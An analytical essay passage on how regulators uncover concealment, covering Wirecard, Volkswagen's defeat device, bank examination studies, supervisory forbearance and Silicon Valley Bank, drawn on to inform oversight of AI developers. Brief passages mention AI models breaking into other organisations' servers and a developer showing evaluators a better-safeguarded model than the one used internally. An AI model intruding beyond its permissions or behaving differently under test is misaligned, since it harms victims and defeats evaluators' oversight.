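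The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, investigated BaFin and FREP in its *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020). EU Reporter's summary, *ESMA nustato trūkumus, susijusius su Vokietijos „Wirecard“ finansinės atskaitomybės priežiūra* (2020), lists deficiencies in BaFin's independence from companies and from the government, both bodies' monitoring of the market, FREP's examination procedures, and the effectiveness of the system as a whole. The review covered only the enforcement of financial reporting, so it did not assess the short-selling ban. ESMA was also poorly placed to judge the ban because it had endorsed it in February 2019. Sven Giegold, a German member of the European Parliament, called the framework of such reviews narrow in *ESMA report on Wirecard reveals deficits at BaFin* (2020).

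A committee of inquiry of the Bundestag, the German parliament, examined the ban and the complaint as well as the accounts. Evidence to the inquiry showed that the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, had not shared BaFin's view that the ban was justified.

A routine check with the banks exposed the missing money. After further articles in October 2019, Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG to clear its name, but in April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify the profits from the Asian partners. EY, the company's regular auditor, then asked the two Philippine banks to confirm the accounts. They said that Wirecard was not their client and that the documents showing the balances were false. On 22 June the company admitted that the €1.9 billion probably did not exist, five years after the first articles and almost seventeen months after the forgery allegations. EY had signed the accounts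 in earlier years. According to the *Financial Times*, it had relied on papers from the trustee and Wirecard without asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money at the time.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen built its deception into its diesel cars, so officials who tested them in the laboratory measured the emissions accurately but reached a false conclusion about emissions on the road. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company installed software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned the full emissions controls on only then. In normal driving the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and contribute to smog.

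Volkswagen's software could easily recognise an emissions test, because a car in the laboratory runs on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the software checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure. Volkswagen gained by running the emissions controls less outside the test. Experts told Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* that doing so can save on warranty claims, improve fuel economy and make a car more enjoyable to drive.

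The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that carmakers must certify that their cars will meet emissions standards. They cannot sell a car in the United States without an EPA certificate. Volkswagen obtained certificates for its diesels from the 2009 model year onwards, and the cars would have passed the standard test however often regulators repeated it.

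The warning came from researchers who were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had found high emissions from diesel cars in Europe. Its director, Drew Kodjak, told Scientific American that the team suspected European tests were weaker than American ones. If so, cars built for the American market should have been cleaner on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the organisation, drove three diesel cars carrying portable measuring equipment.

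Their report, published in May 2014, found that on the road a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the equipment or the roads could not easily explain the result. Both Volkswagens had passed the researchers' laboratory tests. Yacobucci (2015), summarising the EPA's later findings for Congress, gave a range of 10 to 40 times the standard and put the number of cars at nearly half a million.

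The road measurements prompted the regulators' investigation, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts, but they did not prove intent. When officials asked for an explanation, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it began recalling the cars for a software update that it said would fix the problem. California's regulator tested the updated cars in May 2015, including on the road, and found emissions were still too high. The state regulator and the EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company gave a proper explanation. Volkswagen admitted to the test-cheating software on 3 September, and the EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September.

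Volkswagen's deception lasted through about seven years of sales. After the road figures became public, regulators needed another sixteen months to get the truth, which they did by withholding something the company needed. They could tell from the measurements that Volkswagen's explanations were wrong, but only Volkswagen could readily say what its software did.

### What an outside source can confirm

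Confirmation from a source outside the firm's control would have exposed Madoff and did expose Wirecard. JPMorgan's trading partners unintentionally provided the same kind of check. Measurements taken outside the agreed test exposed Volkswagen. These checks are simple in principle but can easily go wrong.

A source outside the company is not necessarily independent of it. Wirecard's trustee was a separate person, but his papers supported the company's false account. An investigator who relies on a contact chosen by the company, or receives a bank's letter through the company, may be getting only the company's own account. The safest course is to find the bank's address independently, write to the bank directly and have it reply directly.

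An investigator who works inside a company may still depend on it for information. The OCC's examiners at JPMorgan sat close to the people they supervised but relied on reports the bank had prepared. An evaluator embedded in an AI company would be in much the same position if staff chose which test results to show. To get independent information, the evaluator would need to search the original records and compare them with something the company did not write.

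The usefulness of outside sources for checking an AI developer's claims depends on the claim. If a model breaks into another organisation's servers, the victim has its own logs. If a developer rents computing power, the cloud provider's billing records could show that it ran a larger training project than it had declared. But outside records are of little use until somebody reads them, and two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins. A bad result in an internal safety test leaves no trace with a bank, a trading partner or a victim, so a regulator would need the original test data or a person who had seen it to confirm the result.

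The Volkswagen case has a closer parallel in AI testing. Without any deceptive software, a developer could give evaluators a model with stronger safeguards than the version its own staff use. The equivalent of driving the car on the road would be to examine how the internal model behaves in the company's daily work, under conditions the company has not arranged.

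## How much do bank examiners find?

The examiners stationed at JPMorgan missed the growth of a $157 billion portfolio, but one famous failure doesn't show what examiners usually find. Economists have recently studied that question using confidential records of more than 200,000 bank examinations. They found that examiners are more effective than you would expect from the scandals, though mostly with ordinary loans at small and medium-sized banks. Many of these economists work for the agencies they are assessing, so their findings call for some caution, but few outsiders can get the data.

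### How an examination works

Every American bank files a balance sheet and an income statement each quarter on a standard public form, the Call Report. The bank fills in the form itself and has much discretion, especially over how much to set aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. Examiners check how it has used that discretion. They visit most banks every 12 or 18 months, according to *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025). The average visit lasts about a month, and the bank knows the date well in advance. Banks with $10 billion or more in assets face joint or continuous examinations.

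Examiners don't have time to read every loan file, so they take a sample. For each loan, they look at the borrower's finances, the collateral and the payment record, and decide whether the bank graded it correctly. From best to worst, the grades are pass, special mention, substandard, doubtful and loss.

Downgrading a single loan can greatly change a bank's accounts. *Internal Loan Ratings, Supervision, and Procyclical Leverage* (Gaul, Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified rule under which a bank sets aside 20 percent of a loan rated substandard, 50 percent of one rated doubtful and all of one rated loss. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans and $8 million in equity, the owners' money that absorbs losses. If examiners move a $10 million loan from pass to doubtful, the bank has to set aside $5 million, and its equity falls to $3 million before tax. The bank must then correct any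 Call Report that showed the higher figure.

Examiners summarize their view of a bank in a CAMELS rating, named after its six components: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can pay out cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. Each component and the bank as a whole get a mark from 1, the best, to 5. The ratings and the list of problems the bank has to fix, known as Matters Requiring Attention, are confidential supervisory information, which neither the bank nor the supervisor may publish. Supervisors can also issue formal orders, which they do publish. The most drastic, Prompt Corrective Action, requires a bank with too little capital to raise more and restricts its business.

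How examiners should rate a bank's management is in dispute. FFIEC (2026), the council through which the banking agencies set common standards, proposed in May to tie ratings more closely to a bank's financial condition. Under the proposal, examiners would no longer give management special consideration in the overall rating or look at how well it responds to auditors and supervisors, according to Mondaq's *FFIEC Proposes Comprehensive Revisions To The CAMELS Rating System* (2026). They would generally give a 3 or worse for weak risk management only if it created a "material financial risk", though they could still do so for unreliable reporting to regulators.

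Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, argues that the CAMELS management rating has counted problems that other components already capture (ABA Banking Journal, *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system*, 2026). Rossi thinks that less scrutiny of management would keep regulators from seeing trouble ahead (*Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, 2026). By August, banks, credit unions and supervisors were complaining that the proposal left "material financial risk" undefined (Campbell, *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, 2026). The change matters for detecting concealment because managers who ignore their auditors may be hiding something long before any loss appears in the accounts.

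### Ratings before a failure

Correia and colleagues followed about 10,000 banks from 2000 to 2023 and compared the ratings of the roughly 550 that failed with those of banks in general.

| CAMELS rating | All banks | Within five years of failure | Within one year of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 6% | 1% |
| 2 | 57% | 46% | 6% |
| 3 | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| 5 | 1% | 24% | 70% |

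Shortly before a failure, the supervisor nearly always knows the bank is in trouble. A warning system based on the ratings would catch about 75 percent of the banks that fail within a year and wrongly flag fewer than 1 percent of the others. If 25 of 5,000 banks were about to fail, it would catch about 19 and wrongly flag up to 50. Most of the flagged banks would survive, but a supervisor can look again at 69 banks far more easily than at 5,000.

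The ratings are much less useful as an early warning. More than half of the ratings in the five years before failure were still 1 or 2, and simple measures of financial performance predicted distant failures better than the ratings did. The ratings' accuracy in the final year also partly reflects the supervisors' own decisions, because a supervisor who rates a bank 5 may then help to close it. Of 557 failures since 2000, all but 28 fell on a Friday, the day the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and handles failed banks, prefers to close them.

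Banks' corrections to their accounts are better evidence that examiners find something. Banks revise their reported income and equity much more often during the month of an examination and just after it. In the quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30 percent chance of revising its equity downwards, compared with 3 percent for banks that survived. Failing banks' equity fell by about 9 percent of assets over their last five years, and about 4 of those 9 percentage points appeared only when the banks revised their reports.

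Examiners caused at least some of these corrections. Revisions were more common after examinations led by federal officials than after those led by state officials, even at banks where the two took turns on a fixed schedule. That difference would be unlikely if banks had planned all the corrections anyway and only delayed the paperwork until the visit. Correia and colleagues can't tell whether the banks would otherwise have corrected their accounts later or never. Advance notice may also let a bank adjust its accounts before examiners arrive. They cite Italian research in which banks reclassified more loans as bad after unexpected inspections.

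### What a stricter examiner changes

Comparing strictly and leniently supervised banks is misleading, because supervisors are strictest with banks already in trouble. Correia and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same alternating schedule. Earlier research had shown that federal examiners give the same bank worse ratings than state examiners do. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, banks last examined by the state were due for a federal examination. Their place in the schedule did not depend on their health, and banks due for federal and state examinations had similar ratings, size, profits and capital beforehand.

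The researchers counted a bank as strictly supervised if federal examiners led at least one examination there in the 18 months after Lehman's failure. They used the examination schedule to separate visits that were already due from those prompted by a bank's troubles. The comparison covered about 3,600 banks and ran to the end of 2013.

| Outcome | Effect of strict supervision | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
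| Chance of a rating of 3 or worse | +9.5 points | 21% |
| Money set aside for bad loans, as a share of loans | +0.24 points | 0.91% |
| Total dividends, as a share of pre-crisis assets | −1.4 points | 11% |
| Chance of a public enforcement action | +5.7 points | 18% |
| Chance of failure | +3.2 points | 3.4% |
| Time from Lehman's failure to closure, failed banks only | −432 days | 962 days |
| Cost to the FDIC, as a share of a failed bank's assets | −9.2 points | 22% |

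Strictly supervised banks reported slightly less equity than leniently supervised banks, even though they had paid out less to shareholders. Correia and colleagues infer that the leniently supervised banks were overstating their equity. The early visit had effects for years because examiners kept returning to banks they had already marked as troubled.

The results on closure time and cost are less certain than the rest. They come from only 116 failures, and the cost estimate is not statistically significant at the usual level. Strict supervision also had a drawback, since these banks lent less during the crisis. Some of the banks that examiners closed might have recovered, which is one argument for patience with a known problem.

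The experiment also cannot show whether federal examiners learned more than state examiners or judged the same facts more harshly. The study defines a strict examiner as one who gives a worse rating to a bank with the same financial performance, and either difference could lead to a worse rating.

### What examiners learn by being there

Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (*Bank Supervision as Information Production*, 2026) tried to isolate what examiners learn. They studied 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. The Federal Reserve rates these companies on a similar scale from 1 to 5. The researchers predicted each rating from the company's accounts, its previous rating and, for listed companies, stock-market data. They then rounded the prediction to a whole grade and measured how far the actual rating differed from it.

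The model explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation in ratings. Examiners departed from its predictions by an average of 0.219 of a grade. Because the researchers counted only whole grades, examiners can have departed in at most about 22 percent of cases. The model uses the previous rating, which is confidential and already reflects what earlier examiners found. The departures therefore measure only what the latest examination added, and the result does not show that public data could replace most examinations.

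Examiners departed further from the prediction when they were better able to learn private information. Departures were 12 percent smaller when examiners worked off-site, 15 percent smaller when their office was more than 50 miles from the bank, and about 20 percent smaller when the company was listed on a stock exchange. Working on-site made a difference mainly at unlisted companies; investors and analysts already publish a great deal about listed ones. In comparisons of different examiners of the same company, the effect of distance remained but the effect of working on-site weakened, perhaps because few companies switched between on-site and off-site examinations.

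An examiner who departs from the predicted rating may not be improving on it. An examiner from the same town may know the company better, or may just be friendlier with its managers. Ratings also depend on the examiner's temperament. Examiners who had rated other companies one grade tougher than predicted rated the next company about a quarter of a grade tougher.

Beyhaghi and colleagues reply that the departures predict what companies do next, even after adjusting for each examiner's habits. After a rating one grade tougher than predicted, a company's assets were about 6 percent smaller the following year and its capital ratio was higher. However, a company has to respond to a bad rating whether or not the examiner is right. The results for lenient ratings fit the theory less well, because bad loans rose afterwards by 0.1 percent of assets, from an average of 1.3 percent. They should not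 have risen if examiners had been lenient because they had learned something reassuring. There is a good case that examiners gain private information by being close to a bank, but the study doesn't show that they always interpret it correctly.

### Loans chosen at random

The best evidence that examiners correct a bank's own records comes from the Shared National Credit Program, in which federal agencies jointly review large loans that several banks share. Gaul and colleagues found that the grades on these loans worsened by an average of 0.07 of a grade a year, and concluded that banks grade loans too generously at first. The average decline alone is weak evidence for this, because a loan that starts in the best grade can only get worse. But grades also fell further on loans with higher interest rates. The banks had apparently charged for risks that they left out of their grades, though not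 necessarily to deceive anyone.

An experiment built into the program gives a cleaner test. Between 2007 and 2015, banks submitted a grade for every eligible loan before they knew which loans examiners would read, so the submission shows what grade a loan would have kept without an examination. The agencies chose some loans to examine for specific reasons and drew the others at random, with odds that depended on the loan's size, its earlier grade and the type of lender.

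Gaul and colleagues estimate that examinations made the grades 41.8 percent more timely, through downgrades. That figure measures timeliness, not the share of loans downgraded, which was only about 3 percent in the study's summary data. The researchers also tested whether the random draw was related to changes the banks had made before the examination, and found that it was not.

Examinations also affected the grades of loans that examiners had not read. When examiners read a larger share of a bank's loans to one industry, the bank later downgraded more of its other loans to that industry. The share that examiners had downgraded had no such effect, so Gaul and colleagues think the banks were learning from the examinations and not just trying to avoid more downgrades. If so, banks had graded some loans too generously because they lacked information, though the interest rates suggest that in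 other cases they already had it.

### What a regulator of AI companies would lack

All three studies rely on problems that eventually became visible because a bank failed, a loan went bad or an examiner changed a figure. A bank that hid its losses and then recovered would look healthy in the data, so none of the studies can estimate how much examiners miss. The experiment with strict supervision covers only state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Examples from larger banks include JPMorgan's derivatives and Silicon Valley Bank, which was rated 2, or "satisfactory", before it failed in 2023.

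Examiners also have the advantage that loans are familiar. Lenders can see whether a loan was repaid, and they have long records of which kinds go bad. The agencies rate more than 8,500 institutions on one scale, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026), and every commercial bank reports its loans and losses in standard categories. Researchers can test warning signs against records of bank failures going back to 1865. Correia and colleagues compared confidential ratings with failures between 2000 and 2023 and found that a bank rated 5 had about a 30 percent chance of failing within three years.

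A regulator could give an AI developer a rating of 5, but nobody would know what outcome to expect from that rating. There are only a few frontier developers, and they have no common form for reporting dangerous test results and no long history of disasters to learn warning signs from. Outsiders know little about their unreleased models, as with the unlisted banks, so an inspection could reveal a lot, but the inspector would have much less to compare the findings with than a bank examiner does.

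A regulator that sampled a developer's test records could still, as in the shared-loan reviews, have the developer grade the seriousness of each incident before learning which ones inspectors would examine. If both sides had agreed on what the grades mean, the difference between the developer's grades and the inspectors' would show how far the developer understates its problems.

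## Why do supervisors who know of a problem act late?

American bank supervisors have usually given a bank one of their two worst ratings by the time it fails. Many of these banks stay open for months after the rating and keep losing money.

Delaying action on a known problem is called forbearance, a word that economists often reserve for leaving a bank open when the supervisor could close it. Forbearance can be sensible if the bank recovers or if closing it would damage others. But a supervisor can also help a failing firm look healthy, and so take part in the concealment.

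### The savings and loan crisis

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money as fixed-rate mortgages for up to thirty years. When interest rates rose steeply around 1980, thrifts had to pay savers more than the old mortgages earned. The mortgages also lost value, and by 1982 the industry as a whole was insolvent at market prices, meaning it owed more than it owned.

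The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated the thrifts, responded by making their accounts look better. It lowered the minimum capital requirement from 5 to 3 percent between 1980 and 1982, and it let thrifts that sold mortgages at a loss spread the loss over many years. It also let a thrift that took over an insolvent rival record the rival's shortfall as an asset called goodwill. If the rival owed $100 million and had assets of $80 million, the buyer could record the $20 million difference as goodwill, count it as capital, and write it off over as long as 40 years.

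The Bank Board had reasons for this besides protecting its reputation. Interest rates might fall and restore the value of the mortgages, and from 1982 they did fall. The Board also lacked the money to do much else. By one estimate, paying off the insured depositors of the insolvent thrifts in 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, while the thrifts' insurance fund held about $6 billion. But Congress and several states had allowed thrifts to make riskier investments, and the insolvent ones had little to lose by making them. The FDIC economists Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut later put the total cost of the crisis at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Delay does not explain the whole increase, because falling property prices also ruined thrifts that had been solvent in 1983.

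Lincoln Savings, in California, shows how political pressure can enter a single case. Charles Keating's company bought the thrift in 1984 and moved its money into land, shares and high-risk bonds. Examiners from San Francisco found that Lincoln had broken the limits on such investments. In April 1987, five US senators who had received political donations from Keating or raised money from him for their causes met the regulators about the case. In May, the San Francisco office recommended that the Bank Board seize Lincoln. The Board's chairman left office the next month, and under his successor the Board took the case away from San Francisco.

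The government seized Lincoln in April 1989, almost two years after the recommendation, at a cost to taxpayers of about $3 billion. In the meantime, Lincoln's branches kept selling the parent company's uninsured bonds to customers, many of them elderly. It is hard to say how much of the delay the senators caused, since the new chairman also distrusted the San Francisco examiners' handling of the case. But the Bank Board knew of the problem, because its own staff had asked it in writing to act.

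### A gamble with insured deposits

The owner and the supervisor of an insolvent lender can both gain by waiting, even when the public loses. Suppose a lender owes $100 million to insured depositors and has assets worth $96 million. If the supervisor closes it today, the deposit insurer pays $4 million and the owner gets nothing.

The owner would prefer to put the money into a property venture. It has a 30 percent chance of raising the lender's assets to $110 million within a year and a 70 percent chance of reducing them to $80 million. Ignoring interest, the outcomes are as follows.

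| $ million | Close today | Venture succeeds (30%) | Venture fails (70%) | Average if the lender stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 96 | 110 | 80 | 89 |
| Owner receives | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Insurer pays | 4 | 0 | 20 | 14 |

The venture is a bad investment because it turns $96 million into an average of $89 million. The owner still wants it, since he keeps the gains and the insurer bears the losses. The insurer's expected cost rises by $10 million, of which $7 million is lost in the venture and $3 million goes to the owner. Depositors have no reason to object because they get their money back either way.

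If the supervisor closes the lender today, she is certain to have a failure on her record. If she waits, the lender has a 70 percent chance of failing, and if she has an even chance of changing jobs by then, the chance that it fails during her time in office is only 35 percent. A supervisor who fears blame for any failure, whatever its size, will wait, even though waiting more than triples the expected public loss.

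In this example, the delay increases the loss only because the lender gambles. If the supervisor left the lender open but made it keep its money in safe assets, the loss would stay at $4 million. Kane (2020) argues in *Masters of Illusion* that any guarantor needs this power to stop a distressed bank from doubling its bets. He adds that what he calls "zombies", insolvent banks that survive because a government rescue is expected, also hurt healthy competitors by squeezing profit margins to unsustainable levels.

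### Reasons for waiting

Economists disagree about how often supervisors wait for selfish reasons. Gallemore (2013), in *Does bank opacity enable regulatory forbearance?*, traces the idea that supervisors delay to protect their careers to Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor, who argued in 1993 that closing a bank can signal to the public that its supervisor is not very good. Edward Kane had described a similar motive in 1989, writing that regulators hope a bank will recover before anyone blames them. In *Masters of Illusion* he goes further and claims that policymakers want accounting rules loose enough to slow the release of bad news. He also thinks politicians would never appoint a supervisor fully committed to disclosing such news, but he leaves the evidence to a later essay.

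Closing banks also takes people and money. Gallemore reports that the FDIC once sent about 80 people to take over a bank with 100 employees. A supervisor with hundreds of failing banks cannot close them all at once. Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç found that regulators are more likely to show forbearance during a crisis, an effect they call "too many to fail".

Alan Morrison and Lucy White gave the best-known argument that forbearance can be right. In their 2013 model, a bank failure makes depositors doubt the supervisor's competence, so they may also withdraw money from healthy banks under the same supervisor. In the example above, waiting costs the insurer an extra $10 million on average. If closing the lender today would cause a panic costing other banks more than $10 million, and closing it next year would cause none, waiting is better. If closing it next year would cause the same panic,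 waiting avoids the panic only 30 percent of the time, so the panic would have to cost more than about $33 million to justify the delay. The argument is therefore strongest when the crisis is short.

It also assumes that silence keeps people calm. Bischof, Laux and Leuz (2020) give some reason to doubt that in *Accounting for Financial Stability*. They studied 20 major American and European banks in the 2007–08 crisis and found that markets had begun to worry before the banks disclosed their exposure to troubled assets, such as risky American mortgages. Many banks later had to revise their figures upwards. The researchers found little sign that the disclosures destabilised the banks, for example in the price of insurance against a bank's default. They do not claim that earlier disclosure would have been safe, since nobody can observe what it would have done.

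Splitting authority between supervisors can also cause delay. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared state and federal examiners, who took turns examining the same banks. From 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in ratings of management, where examiners have the most discretion.

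Agarwal and colleagues found that state regulators were more lenient, relative to federal ones, when the local economy was weak. Local unemployment explained more of the leniency than any other factor they tested. This suggests that state officials worried about what tough supervision would do to local borrowers, and were not simply less thorough. Shortages of money and trained staff also mattered. The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the theory that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

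States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and their failed banks' assets sold at deeper discounts. That comparison alone is weak evidence that leniency does harm, because a local recession can cause both leniency and failures. But among individual banks, a wider gap between the state and federal ratings also predicted later distress. The study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets and ratings of 3 or better, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, although one of the researchers said the results also held for worse-rated banks.

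### Did supervisors know about the hidden losses?

A supervisor may find it easier to leave a weak bank open when outsiders can't see the weakness. *Bank financial reporting opacity and regulatory intervention* (Gallemore, 2022) tested this on American commercial banks in the 2007–09 crisis, when regulators closed 276 of them and took severe enforcement action against 1,245. It measured how far each bank's provisions, the money set aside for bad loans, lagged behind the deterioration of its lending. Banks that were slow to recognise losses were 10 percent less likely to face closure or severe enforcement action, according to Chicago Booth's *An Argument for Less Transparency in Banking*.

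Gallemore thinks the supervisors mostly knew of the banks' problems but felt less pressure to act because depositors and journalists did not know. The result could also mean that the banks fooled their supervisors. But supervisors see loan files that nobody else sees, and most of the roughly 7,000 banks in his sample were small, with simple lending businesses that an examiner could understand. The link between slow accounting and leniency was also stronger where supervisors had more reason to hold back, such as in states where many other banks were weak. It appeared mainly in the later part of the crisis, when the deposit insurance fund was at its lowest.

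Ignorance could also explain some of this. Late in a crisis, overworked examiners in a state full of weak banks may miss more losses, not just tolerate more. Gallemore also found that the link disappeared at banks that stock analysts followed. He takes this as a sign that forbearance needs secrecy, but analysts may equally have told supervisors something they didn't know. One result from his 2013 draft is harder to explain by ignorance. The link was stronger at banks with more uninsured deposits, whose owners have the most to lose and so the most reason to withdraw their money. Nervous depositors should, if anything, alert a supervisor who has missed a problem.

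Forbearance seems the more likely explanation for part of the effect, but the study infers what supervisors knew from what they did. Supervisors' confidential ratings of the banks would allow a better test. If slow banks received ratings as bad as those of prompt banks but fewer orders, supervisors knew of the problems and held back. Better ratings for the slow banks would suggest that supervisors didn't know, or that leniency had already affected the ratings.

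The supervisors could at least have suspected that provisions were too small. Bischof and colleagues compared the provisions of 237 American banks with market estimates at the height of the crisis. The provisions were low, and the market estimates turned out to be roughly right. Very few banks disclosed the losses they expected. Accounting rules at the time, which many people blamed for the delay, restricted when a bank could record a loss but did not prevent such disclosure. In a later review by the European Central Bank, the banks with the tightest capital constraints had understated their losses most. Bischof and colleagues stress that they could not see what each bank privately expected, so none of this proves that the American banks deliberately misreported.

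### Silicon Valley Bank

The records of Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB) failure leave much less doubt about what its supervisors knew. The bank served technology companies and the venture capital firms that funded them. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as customers deposited money they had raised from investors. The bank put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, as the thrifts' mortgages had in 1980. Rates rose from 0.25 to 4.5 percent during 2022. At the end of that year, 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

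On 8 March 2023, SVB's parent announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, and California's regulator closed it that day. The FDIC later estimated the cost to the deposit insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

The Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, reviewed its own work that April. The review's *Executive Summary* reports that when SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, which are problems that supervisors have formally told a bank to fix. That was about three times as many as similar banks had. Supervisors had issued 54 findings to SVB since 2019.

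| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Moved SVB's parent into the group for banks with over $100 billion in assets |
| May 2021 | Rated the bank's liquidity 1, the best grade, after examining it the previous autumn |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity but left the rating alone |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings on the board, internal audit and risk management |
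| August 2022 | Downgraded SVB for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Found the bank's interest-rate models unreliable and planned another downgrade |
| February 2023 | Briefed the Federal Reserve Board on rising rates, with SVB as an example of a bank at serious risk |
| March 2023 | Had still not delivered a formal agreement on repairs when the bank failed |

Supervisors first downgraded SVB nine months after finding problems with its liquidity. The examiners who found the problems in November 2021 thought they were fundamental, but colleagues had rated the bank satisfactory that July, and staff doubted whether they could reasonably change the rating so soon. In August 2022 they lowered the liquidity rating only from 1 to 2, which still meant satisfactory. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* adds that SVB had only partly fixed its emergency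 funding plan when it failed, sixteen months after examiners had criticised the plan.

From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive a wave of withdrawals. Supervisors accepted the bank's claim that the shortfall was "operational", although it broke a federal rule and they should have demanded that the bank fix it immediately. They also spent more than seven months drafting the agreement they never delivered. As late as January 2023, they thought the liquidity rating might go either up or down, according to minutes of a ratings meeting described in the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*.

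Part of the delay came from how the Federal Reserve divides its work. The San Francisco Reserve Bank had formal authority to change SVB's ratings, but in practice it sought the agreement of staff at the Board in Washington, who also graded its performance as a supervisor. Those grades were good, and in 2022 the Board's staff praised the "superior ability" of the team supervising SVB. The review calls the whole process too deliberative, with officials continuing to collect evidence until they all agreed.

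In 2018 Congress also relaxed the rules for medium-sized banks, and the Federal Reserve then raised the threshold for its stricter supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. It estimates that this delayed stricter supervision of SVB by at least three years. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though no written policy required it. In 2021 they told SVB to expect an agreement about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it.

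Forbearance was only part of the reason for SVB's failure. Supervisors had also underestimated the main danger, interest-rate risk. The bank had exceeded its own limits on this risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with a breach by changing its model's assumptions, much as JPMorgan had done in 2012. In three successive annual examinations, examiners mentioned weaknesses, but they issued no formal finding on them until November 2022. Of the 31 open findings, 13 concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, and only one concerned interest-rate risk modelling.

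These numbers support a competing interpretation. According to testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), examiners had been acting like management consultants and should concentrate on core financial risks. If so, tougher supervision alone would have produced more findings about the wrong things. This argument explains well why interest-rate risk got so little attention, but not why supervisors took so long to act on six liquidity findings, which concerned a core risk.

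The review is also a self-assessment, led by an official who favoured stricter regulation than his predecessor. But the inspector general, who works separately from the supervisors, criticised the late downgrades too. The inspector general's office had earlier reviewed 35 small banks that failed between 2009 and 2011 and found that many examiners had identified key risks but had not acted in time, as the Federal Reserve recalled in 2023.

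Faster action might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). The review concluded that stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient but might not have prevented its failure, according to regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

### Should supervisors publish their ratings?

Depositors did not learn of Silicon Valley Bank's August 2022 downgrade until after the bank had failed. The letter that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2022) and California's regulator sent to the bank's directors was marked "restricted". It was confidential supervisory information, which belongs to the supervisor even when the bank holds a copy. The Federal Reserve released the letter in April 2023.

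Supervisors defend the secrecy by arguing that a published bad rating could cause a run and destroy a bank that might have recovered. Banks may also speak more openly to examiners if they know the conversation will stay private. If ratings were published, an examiner might avoid making a deserved downgrade for fear of starting a run.

Secrecy also protects the supervisor from criticism. Bushman (2016) describes the opposing argument that transparency limits forbearance, because investors and depositors who can see a bank's troubles can press its supervisor to intervene promptly. Formal enforcement orders provide some evidence for this. In *Observing Enforcement*, Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy found that regulators issued more of these orders and intervened sooner after a 1989 law required them to make the orders public. But an order usually comes later than a bad rating and specifies what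 the bank must do about the problem. Publishing every rating would be riskier, especially at a bank like SVB, where nearly all deposits were uninsured and could be withdrawn in two days.

Publishing after a delay would avoid much of the risk of a run, and officials would still know that the public would eventually see how long they had waited. The Federal Reserve did this for SVB, but only because the bank had failed. The public therefore cannot see the cases in which supervisors waited and the bank recovered, so it cannot judge how often waiting works.

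### Prompt corrective action

After the savings and loan crisis, Congress tried to limit supervisors' discretion with a 1991 law that introduced prompt corrective action, which ties compulsory measures to a bank's capital. The main ratios compare capital with total assets or with risk-weighted assets. Under the first, a bank with capital below 4 percent of its total assets is undercapitalised, and it must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. Below 3 percent, it faces harsher measures, which can include replacing its managers. At 2 percent or less, the supervisor must normally close it within 90 days. Officials keep some discretion, and Gallemore notes that they may leave such a bank open under a written agreement to restore its capital.

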